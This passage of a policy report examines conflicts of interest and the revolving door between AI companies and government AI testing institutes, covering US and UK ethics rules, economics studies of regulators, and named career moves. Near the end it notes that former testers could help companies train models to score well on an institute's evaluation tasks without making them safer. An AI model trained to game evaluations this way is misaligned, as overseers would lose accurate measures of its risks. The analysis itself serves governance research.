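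These terms are strict, and selling the shares was much more effective than recusal would have been, since a chair who had to avoid everything concerning Anthropic would have been of limited use. The weak point was disclosure. In October 2023 Munby declined to publish the signed statement because it was commercially sensitive. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology first published *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2024) on 18 October 2024, 16 months after he started. Until then, the public had only a general assurance that the department had dealt with his conflicts.

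Matt Clifford, an investor who became the prime minister's adviser on AI opportunities in January 2025, agreed to freeze most of his AI-related holdings rather than sell them, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2025). He couldn't make new investments in the field or change the size of existing ones without written permission. If he received permission to sell, the permanent secretary could limit his gain. He had to try to sell only his stake in Faculty, for no more than its price when he signed the agreement.

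In September 2026 Clifford took a job at Anthropic while chairing the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder. Anthropic said he would stay out of any ARIA business involving the company, but the chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee still called the dual role "a clear conflict of interest". Clifford resigned as ARIA chair within days, saying he didn't want to distract from the agency's work, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*. In *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), the Business and Trade Committee asked ministers what criteria they had used to approve the arrangement. ARIA doesn't test Anthropic's models, so MPs would probably be at least as uneasy about an Anthropic secondee who tested them at AISI.

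### An engineer asked to test her own company's model

Suppose an engineer takes 12 months' unpaid leave from an AI company in January 2026 to work at CAISI. Like Company A's employee, she received units worth $600,000 in December 2024. A third have vested, leaving $400,000 unvested, of which $200,000 will vest while she is in government. In March, CAISI receives her company's new model, and her manager there asks her to find out why it scored badly on a hacking test.

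Section 208 is the main obstacle. She has a conflict because she has unvested shares in the company, is still its employee, and expects to go back. Diagnosing the failures would be personal and substantial work on a matter about one named company.

The ban applies only if the work would have a direct and predictable effect on the company's finances. Her manager might argue that it wouldn't, since CAISI can't block a release and diagnosing one test result may change nothing. That argument is reasonable for some internal experiments but much weaker if the result could delay the launch, lead to costly new safeguards or affect a government contract. Because a mistake would expose her to criminal penalties, a cautious ethics officer would tell her to stay out.

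A waiver looks unlikely because an official would have to certify in writing that $400,000 of shares and a job at the company were too minor to affect her work, and the company's competitors could ask for a copy.

Section 209 probably lets her units keep vesting if her company resembles Company A. If it is closer to a start-up, the opinion doesn't protect her. The Justice Department relied on recusal when it concluded that the shares weren't payment for government work. If she got a waiver and tested her company's model, she could no longer rely on recusal, and the vesting shares would look more like pay from a company whose product she was judging.

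**The impartiality rule** adds nothing at first, because the agency can authorise her work under it only if that work wouldn't breach section 208. The rule would start to matter if she resigned.

Tax relief would help her sell her vested shares, but it wouldn't remove the conflict, since she would still have the unvested units and the job.

She therefore has to hand the transcripts to a colleague. She also can't tell that colleague which failures look like her company's trained refusals, because giving advice counts as taking part.

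### What recusal costs

Recusal removes a fraction *ms* / (*ms* + 1 − *s*) of what she could have contributed, where *s* is the share of tests that involve her company and *m* is the value of her work on one of those tests relative to a test of a rival's model. The value of *m* rises with her advantage at diagnosing her own company's models.

| Value of her work on her own company's models | Company accounts for 20% of tests | Company accounts for 40% of tests |
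|---|---|---|
| Same as on rivals' models | 20% lost | 40% lost |
| Twice as much | 33% lost | 57% lost |
| Three times as much | 43% lost | 67% lost |

CAISI has testing agreements with five large companies, so an even split would give each one 20%. Nobody has measured *m*. It may be well above one, because she would recognise her company's tool formats and stock refusals immediately. But confidentiality would stop her from explaining much of what she recognised unless her company gave permission, so the loss from recusal is smaller. If most of her value lies in general skills, such as spotting a fault in the test software, CAISI would lose little beyond her work on the tests she misses.

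Recruiting from every company wouldn't solve this, because CAISI could find somebody with developer experience for any given test but not somebody who had worked on the model's predecessors. The loss is greatest at a small institute, where there may be nobody else to take over the work.

### Resigning and selling everything

If the engineer resigned, gave up her unvested units and sold the rest, section 208 would no longer bar her from working on her old company's models, but she would lose $400,000 and her guaranteed job. Unless CAISI authorised her, the impartiality rule would still keep her from that work for a year, which is the whole of a 12-month posting.

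The rule would not restrict her in the second year of a two-year posting, but her knowledge would be older by then. If its value halves every 12 months, two-thirds of the total over the two years falls in the first year, when the rule would keep her away. CAISI could reasonably authorise her to take part earlier, on the grounds that few others can do the work, but it would have to defend that decision if her old company did well in the test.

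The company could reduce her loss by letting her units vest before she left. The Justice Department has approved such a deal where a company had made similar ones with other former employees, for instance to help them divide property in a divorce. But if the company did this only for her, the payment could be unlawful, or could trigger the two-year recusal for payments above $10,000, which would be worse than the one-year rule.

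Hogarth's fixed price suggests another option. A company could promise a departing engineer the value of her units on the day she left, so that nothing she did in office could change the amount. The Office of Government Ethics says that a fixed payment from a former employer normally creates no conflict under section 208, unless the official could affect the company's ability or willingness to pay. The payment would still have to be a benefit that the company offers other leavers. This would work best for people who resign, since a fixed price doesn't remove the conflict that comes from still being employed by the company.

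### Testing only rivals' models

The engineer could stay on leave and test only other companies' models. This would still use her general skills, and the Tech Force's recusal assumption implies this arrangement. But rivals have reason to object, because a harsh report on their model might help her company, and she would see an unreleased product before returning there.

American rules recognise the first problem in procurement. In one example in the impartiality rule, an official is buying a restaurant from a developer who has also bid to lease offices to the government. The rule treats the official's impartiality as doubtful in judging either that developer's bid or a competitor's. Only one bidder can win a lease, but several AI models can pass the same test, so the conflict in testing is weaker and may be too indirect to breach section 208. It would be stronger if CAISI were ranking models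 or advising an agency on which one to buy, and she should stay out of that work.

CAISI could reduce the risk by pairing her with a permanent tester and having each record a diagnosis separately. A rival company could still refuse to let her see its model, since companies submit models voluntarily. The institute loses more when a company withdraws from a test than when she misses one.

### Work on methods

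The remaining option is to have her work on methods instead of findings about any company. She could improve the test software, write guidance on spotting disguised refusals, or train permanent staff using models that anyone can download. None of this requires access to a rival's secrets, and the impartiality rule wouldn't apply because it covers only matters with specific parties.

Section 208 is a little broader and can cover a policy that focuses on a small, identifiable group of companies, even if the policy names none of them. A standard test that CAISI plans to use on five developers might be covered, especially if its design would favour her company's models. General tools that anyone can use are much less likely to be covered. An ethics officer should therefore review each project instead of approving "methods" as a category.

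Method work draws mainly on general diagnostic skill, which she is allowed to share and which goes out of date slowly. The best arrangement for an engineer on leave is probably a mix of method work and carefully chosen tests of rivals' models. CAISI would then go without her help on her own company's models, but the company can provide that help itself. A colleague still at the company can openly explain a strange result to CAISI as the company's representative, which the engineer can't do because another criminal statute generally bars federal employees from representing outside parties before the government. CAISI would have to treat the colleague's explanation as coming from an interested party, and its permanent staff would need enough skill to check it.

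## What happens when people go back to the companies?

An engineer on leave can stay out of tests of her own company's models, but recusal doesn't remove the influence of jobs that testers might want next. Any government tester, even one who has resigned from a company and sold every share, may hope to work for an AI company later, and that hope could affect their work years before they leave. Nobody seems to have published a study of this in AI testing. Economists have studied it among patent examiners, government lawyers, credit-rating analysts and financial regulators, and their results look contradictory at first.

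### Leniency, effort or a shared outlook

The usual worry is that officials go easy on firms that may later hire them. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014), a study of lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), calls this the rent-seeking hypothesis. Officials don't have to make a deal with a firm, because avoiding annoying possible employers has much the same effect. This leniency is the best-known route to regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public.

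The same ambition could also have the opposite effect. If firms hire former officials for their expertise, the best way to get a job is to be visibly good at oversight, so officials who want to move to industry will work harder than colleagues who plan to stay. deHaan and colleagues call this the human capital hypothesis. Which effect is stronger depends largely on whether firms hire officials for what they know or for the people they can influence.

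Officials may also come to see things as the industry does without wanting anything from it. Cox and Thomas (2019) raise this concern about the SEC in *Revolving Elites*. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025), they worry that people who move between private firms and the top of SEC divisions may bring cultural biases with them. This is much harder to test, because a shared outlook needn't favour one firm over another.

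### Patent examiners

The strongest evidence of leniency comes from the US patent office. Inventors usually pay a law firm to handle their application, and the firms like to recruit former examiners, who know the process. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) linked about a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the law firms that later hired some of those examiners.

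The study compared each patent examiner's decisions on applications from a future employer with their decisions on applications from other firms. The patent office distributes applications within each technical speciality more or less at random, so examiners couldn't favour a firm by picking its easy cases. They granted patents to their future employers 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points more often than to other firms. The average grant rate was 63%.

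Examiners might have had innocent reasons to favour a firm. They might have learned, for example, that it filed good applications and then decided to work there. Several further results make job-seeking the better explanation:

- Examiners were also more lenient towards other firms in the same ZIP code as their future employer, which were places where they might have worked.
- The effect was larger in years when firms were hiring a lot of examiners.
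- Examiners who later left favoured firms near their old university, while those who stayed at the office did not.

The extra patents also seem to have been weaker, since patents granted to a future employer received 21 to 27% fewer citations from later patents.

Tabakovic and Wollmann don't conclude that governments should restrict where examiners can go. A ban might deter talented people from becoming examiners, and the prospect of a law-firm salary may make examiners work harder on everything, an effect the study could not measure.

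### Government lawyers

deHaan and colleagues traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases over misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the data, 58% were still at the SEC and 31% had joined private law firms, some of which defend companies against the SEC. Since 93% of the cases ended in a settlement, the researchers ignored who won. They measured toughness by the damages collected, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally.

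SEC lawyers who later joined private firms won larger damages than their colleagues in cases that involved damages, and were otherwise about as tough. The difference was clearest among those who joined firms specialising in SEC cases, where a favour would have been most valuable. Lawyers who joined a firm in the top quarter for specialisation had won 28% higher damages than those who joined a middling firm. Criminal proceedings and charges against the chief executive were also about 7% more likely in their cases.

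Talented lawyers may simply win more and get better jobs. The researchers adjusted for education and experience, and pointed out that lawyers who left for other kinds of firm were not unusually tough. Some results also suggested leniency, as lawyers who later joined specialist firms got weaker outcomes on some measures if they worked in Washington, where they were closer to senior officials, or if the firm already employed many former SEC staff.

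The study's most serious gap is that it covers only cases in which the SEC had decided to sue. An investigation that a lawyer dropped to help a future employer would not be in the data. AI testers make similar choices before there is any result to examine, such as which abilities to test and how long to spend on each.

The researchers also looked at lawyers who had joined the SEC from private firms. In a smaller sample of 195 pairings of lawyers and cases, these recruits were not consistently softer or tougher than their colleagues. This is the most direct evidence here on people who arrive from industry. It is mildly reassuring, but the sample is small and the recruits came from law firms, not from the companies accused.

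### Credit analysts and financial regulators

Credit-rating agencies are private companies, but their analysts, like government AI testers, judge products made by firms that might hire them. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared analysts' ratings with those from benchmark agencies and found that analysts who were about to move gave inflated ratings to their future employers, but not to the other firms they rated. Tabakovic and Wollmann describe the effect as modest, at about a tenth of a standard deviation.

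Kempf (2019), in *The Job Rating Game*, found both effects. She studied 245 analysts at Moody's and 24,406 ratings of securities backed by pools of loans, issued from 2000 to 2009. She measured each analyst's accuracy by how much a separate Moody's team later corrected the ratings. More than a quarter of the analysts later joined a prestigious investment bank that sold such securities.

An analyst whose accuracy was one standard deviation above that of comparable colleagues was 78% more likely to get a job at one of these banks. Analysts also became more accurate when their chances of moving to a bank improved, for instance because the banks were recruiting heavily. But analysts who were generous about one bank's deals were more likely to get a job at that bank, even though generosity didn't improve their prospects in general.

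*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) uses data on American financial executives from 2001 to 2015 to study firms that hire former regulators. It finds that firm-specific share-price volatility fell by about 7.5% in the quarter after such a hire, and that firms also borrowed less. It finds little sign of fewer enforcement actions or lower fines in the two years before and after a hire. Shive and Forster could see only public enforcement, however, so they conclude only that any favours were not flagrant.

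### Why the results differ

| Study | Officials | Treatment of future employers | Other findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabakovic and Wollmann | Patent examiners | More patents granted | Leniency extended to other possible employers |
| deHaan and colleagues | SEC lawyers | Mixed signs of favours in a few tests | Tougher cases by those who joined specialist firms |
| Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia | Credit analysts | Inflated ratings | No inflation for other firms |
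| Kempf | Credit analysts | Generosity to a bank raised the chance of a job there | More accurate analysts got hired |
| Shive and Forster | Financial regulators | Little sign of lighter enforcement | Hiring firms became less risky |

The studies seem to contradict each other partly because they make different comparisons. Some compare how one official treats different firms, which reveals favouritism, while others compare officials who leave with those who stay, which is more informative about effort and ability. In Kempf's study, analysts could be more accurate than their colleagues and still favour one bank.

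The future employer's interests also matter. A patent law firm benefits directly when an examiner grants its application, and a bank benefits from a generous rating. But a law firm that defends companies against the SEC loses little when a young government lawyer is tough on another firm's client, and strict enforcement may bring it business.

Leniency is also easier when nobody checks the work. Moody's had a team that corrected ratings, and investors eventually found out which loans had gone bad. Damages in SEC cases are public. But patent examiners' supervisors mostly approve decisions without looking closely, according to Tabakovic and Wollmann, and the citations that could reveal a weak patent take years to accumulate.

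### How AI testing compares

In one important way, AI testing resembles the settings where favouritism appeared, because the companies under test are also the testers' possible employers. There are few of them, since CAISI has agreements with only five large companies. A tester who wanted to keep every option open would have a reason to go easy on all five, which would be hard to detect with no other company to compare them with.

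The difference in pay is also much larger at AISI, where it can be millions of dollars. A patent examiner with two years' experience earns up to about $104,000, and one with a law degree can start at a law firm on as much as $160,000. The larger gap is also somewhat reassuring, because AISI staff who have already turned down that money are probably less willing than most to distort a result to get it back.

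A tester could be lenient without writing anything false. In the earlier invented example, a tester could accurately report a score of 14% without rerunning the 66 spoiled attempts, and an outsider could easily assume there hadn't been time to rerun them. Leniency could also take different forms depending on the test, since a company might welcome a high score for ability but not a finding that its safeguards had failed.

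The prospect of a company job probably encourages testers to work hard where results are easy to verify and to be lenient on judgement calls, such as whether a weak score is believable. This is an inference from the other fields. When AISI's red team broke through GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI could check the claim for itself, and a tester with a record of such findings has good evidence of skill to show an employer.

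Unlike permanent staff, secondees know from the start where they will work next. Recusal keeps them away from their own company's models, and a guaranteed job gives them less reason to please other companies. A permanent tester who is privately considering a move may be more tempted to please a future employer.

### Influence without a bargain

The closest thing to direct evidence on AI comes from interviews. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues asked 17 AI policy experts how the industry might capture American AI policy. The experts mostly worried about weak or missing regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals. Fifteen mentioned the industry's power to set the agenda, 13 mentioned advocacy, and seven mentioned cultural capture through status, in which officials defer to people they admire. These interviews show what well-informed people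 worry about, which may differ from what happens.

A shared outlook would probably show up in which risks a testing institute chooses to study. The risks AISI concentrates on are also the main ones the companies' own safety teams study. Perhaps both are right about which dangers matter most, or perhaps they worry about the same things because their staff have worked together. Counting how many staff came from companies can't show which explanation is right.

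Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise inside government, stronger ethics requirements and independent funding. AI companies are an obvious source of that expertise, but hiring from them could make officials more likely to share the companies' outlook. Hiring some testers from universities and non-profits would help, though many people there also have ties to the companies.

### American rules after leaving

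The main American rule is section 207 of Title 18, the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on former officers, employees, and elected officials*. It doesn't stop anyone from taking a job. It makes it a crime for former officials to contact the government on someone else's behalf, with the intent to influence it, in three main situations:

1. **Permanently**, on a particular matter involving specific parties in which the person took part personally and substantially.
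2. **For two years**, on such a matter if it was pending under the person's official responsibility during their last year in the job.
3. **For one year**, on any matter on which a former senior official seeks action from their old agency.

Suppose a mid-level CAISI evaluator tests a company's model in March and joins that company in June. The permanent ban probably applies to that test, so the evaluator could never write to CAISI on the company's behalf to dispute the result. But the section doesn't stop them from drafting the letter for a colleague to sign. If the company submits a new model the following year, that is probably a separate matter, so the evaluator could argue the company's case in person.

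The two-year limit mostly affects managers, because it depends on responsibility for other people's work. The one-year limit depends mainly on basic pay, which excludes bonuses and the supplement for expensive cities. The threshold was $172,400 in 2021 (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, *Closing the Revolving Door*, 2023), and it rises with top officials' salaries. The Office of Government Ethics announces the new figure each year, most recently in *PA-26-01* (2026). Basic pay on the government's main scale is below the threshold even at the highest grade, so the one-year limit wouldn't normally apply to a mid-level evaluator.

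Congress once set stricter rules for people on loan from companies. Section 207 applies the one-year limit to company staff assigned to agencies under the exchange programme for information technology workers, whatever their pay. It also bars them for a year from helping anyone with that agency's contracts. But that programme is closed to new assignments, and section 207 probably doesn't cover NIST's guest researchers.

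The section also lets former officials pass on purely scientific or technical information under procedures that the agency accepts. This exception is sensible for testing, since CAISI would often want a former tester to explain a model's odd behaviour. But it also covers much of what a returning engineer would have to say, and an explanation of a bad score can be hard to separate from an argument against it.

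A rival company might worry more about its secrets than about lobbying. It is unclear whether the Trade Secrets Act still binds a tester who has left the government. Ordinary trade-secret law still applies, but the rival would find it hard to prove that a former tester's good idea came from its model.

Kalmenovitz and colleagues suggest that officials take these limits seriously. Using records of 22 million federal employees, they found that salaries clustered just below the threshold in 33 agencies, apparently because staff turned down raises to avoid the limits. Affected staff gave up about $6,400 on average. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* found similar behaviour among congressional staff after a 2007 law restricted lobbying by higher-paid staff.

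The SEC was exempt from the pay-based limit until 2013. Kalmenovitz and colleagues report that when the exemption ended, SEC lawyers above the pay threshold became more active in enforcement, which suggests that the prospect of industry jobs had been holding them back. This is hard to reconcile with deHaan and colleagues' results for earlier years, though that study covered only how lawyers handled cases the SEC had already filed. Kalmenovitz and colleagues also estimate that extending the limit to two years would reduce leniency by only 0.5% and the supply of recruits by 0.13%, partly because people can stay below the threshold. They think stronger internal supervision might achieve more.

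### British rules after leaving

Britain's rules extend to more junior officials. The *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* cover civil servants at every grade, for two years after they leave if they are senior and normally for one year if they aren't. Below the top grades, people must apply for approval only in certain circumstances, such as when they have had official dealings with the new employer in their last two years or have seen commercially sensitive information about its competitors.

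An AISI tester who joined a company whose model they had tested would meet the first condition, and probably the second if they had also tested a rival's model. The department could then approve the move unconditionally, impose a waiting period, ban the person from lobbying, or keep them out of parts of the new employer's business for up to two years. The department sometimes pays people during a waiting period. In principle these rules suit AI testing much better than section 207, because they address lobbying and also the risk that an employer will gain from inside knowledge.

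The weaknesses are in enforcement and openness. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) advised on the most senior cases until the government closed it on 13 October 2025. Its former chair, Eric Pickles, told MPs that it was "dead in the water" and "next to useless" (Markson 2025, *Revolving-doors shakeup*). Former ministers' cases went to the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards and civil servants' cases to the Civil Service Commission, according to the official notice, *ACOBA's closure*. The commission's head described the new job as advising on exit as well as regulating entry (Stuart 2025, *Advising on exits*).

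The change made little difference to testers, because the commission handles only the top grades and special advisers. Departments still decide everyone else's cases, and they publish summaries only for senior civil servants. In April 2026 the commission began auditing how departments apply the rules at lower grades (Markson, 2026, *Civil Service Commission launches review of revolving-doors rules*). That audit could show whether mid-level moves to AI companies get serious scrutiny.

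The rules may not cover company secondees. The guidance lists civil servants on secondment to other organisations among those it covers, but doesn't mention people seconded into the civil service. It's also unclear whether returning to an employer they never left counts as taking up a new appointment. If the rules don't apply, AISI would have to put any limits on what secondees do afterwards into the secondment agreement.

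### Who has moved

Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, made the best-known move from either institute to an AI company when she joined Anthropic, where she has led work on using its models for public benefit. If she worked personally on the company's testing agreement, which was signed while she was director, the permanent ban would prevent her from lobbying the government over it. No other conditions appear to be public, and American agencies don't have to publish any. There is no public evidence that she favoured the company, which signed its agreement at the same time as its main rival.

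The British record is more detailed because the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) publishes its decisions on senior staff. The department doesn't say in these decisions that any of the people below worked at AISI.

| Person and former post | New employer | Gap between jobs | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daisy McGregor, deputy director, AI international policy | Anthropic, external affairs | 18 days (March 2025) | No contact with government for 3 months; 1-year ban on lobbying for Anthropic's particular benefit |
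| Imran Shafi, director of AI policy | Nscale, a data-centre company | Not stated | 1-year lobbying ban |
| James Lowe, head of AI engineering | Anthropic, technical staff | 1 day (December 2025) | No use of privileged information; no lobbying ban |
| Liam Wilkinson, head of AI incubation | Tony Blair Institute, engineer | 13 days (April 2026) | 1-year lobbying ban |

The conditions don't follow an obvious pattern. Wilkinson was banned from lobbying when joining a policy institute as an engineer (DSIT 2026). Lowe received no such ban when joining a company that sells AI, although his post was also technical. McGregor's ban had a large exception that let her work on every part of a cooperation agreement the government had recently signed with Anthropic. Exceptions like this are a reasonable attempt to let useful contact continue, but they leave the company's new employee free to deal with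 former colleagues on the subjects she knows best.

Politicians and their advisers have moved too. Rishi Sunak, whose government created AISI, became a paid senior adviser to Anthropic in October 2025, according to ACOBA's *Advice Letter* on his appointment. His former chief of staff, Liam Booth-Smith, also joined the company. Booth-Smith had been at a meeting with the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in May 2023, but ACOBA saw little risk that the job would look like a reward, because he attended as an observer and took no decisions specific to Anthropic. The system deals less well with people who hold both jobs at once. Matt Clifford's arrangement at the research funder ARIA lasted only five days (Stan, 2026, *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*).

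American companies have also recruited from government for political access and for security. 财联社's *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (2026), a Chinese news-agency report, says that Anthropic appointed at least two former Trump administration officials during 2026, one of them to its board, and that OpenAI was also hiring from the administration. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes companies recruiting from the intelligence agencies to protect themselves against foreign spies, which governments presumably want them to do.

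None of this is unusual for large American companies. The CLS Blue Sky Blog article describes a study of 6,430 directors and executives at S&P 500 companies. Of these, 495 had worked in government, and more than a third of those 495 had joined their company within two years of leaving public service. The published cases involve leaders, policy officials and senior engineers, but not the ordinary testers who read transcripts and decide whether a score is believable, because they are too junior to appear.

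### What returners bring to the companies

A company that hires a former tester also gets someone who knows how to look for its mistakes. The rotator studies found that the lending organisation usually learns from a secondment, and here some of what the company learns could make models safer. For example, a tester who was at AISI during the Mythos 5 incident would probably insist on live monitoring of the company's own tests.

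Shive and Forster's results are the best evidence from another field that hiring people from government can make a company more careful. Risk fell at firms that hired a former regulator, and these firms were more likely to have a chief risk officer and a risk committee on the board. Risk didn't fall at firms that hired someone from an agency that didn't regulate them, which suggests that relevant expertise mattered. But the hiring may not have caused the drop, because a firm that has already decided to become more careful, possibly because its regulator told it to, may hire a former regulator as part of that decision.

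Rules also create demand for people who understand them. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* reports that firms appointed between 10% and 29% more former regulators after the rules that applied to them were substantially tightened. Those firms may have wanted help with compliance, influence over the agency, or both. AI companies face few binding rules on testing so far, so they have less reason to hire testers for compliance. They probably value testers more for their technical skill and knowledge of how governments think.

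It is less clear whether people carry public-interest habits with them. Government testers get used to asking what would happen if a result were wrong and writing for readers with no stake in the product. One or two such people on a company's evaluation team might change how it reports uncertainty, but they would be working to the company's deadlines and earning its shares. None of the studies followed former officials closely enough to show whether such habits last.

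The same knowledge can also help a company pass tests without making its model safer. Someone who knows which tasks an institute uses, and what score causes concern, could help train a model to do well on those tasks. Confidentiality rules forbid passing on the questions, but a former tester can still remember which kinds of task the institute finds most revealing. An institute can reduce this risk by replacing some of its private tasks whenever a tester leaves for a company, but this takes staff time that a small body like CAISI can't easily spare.
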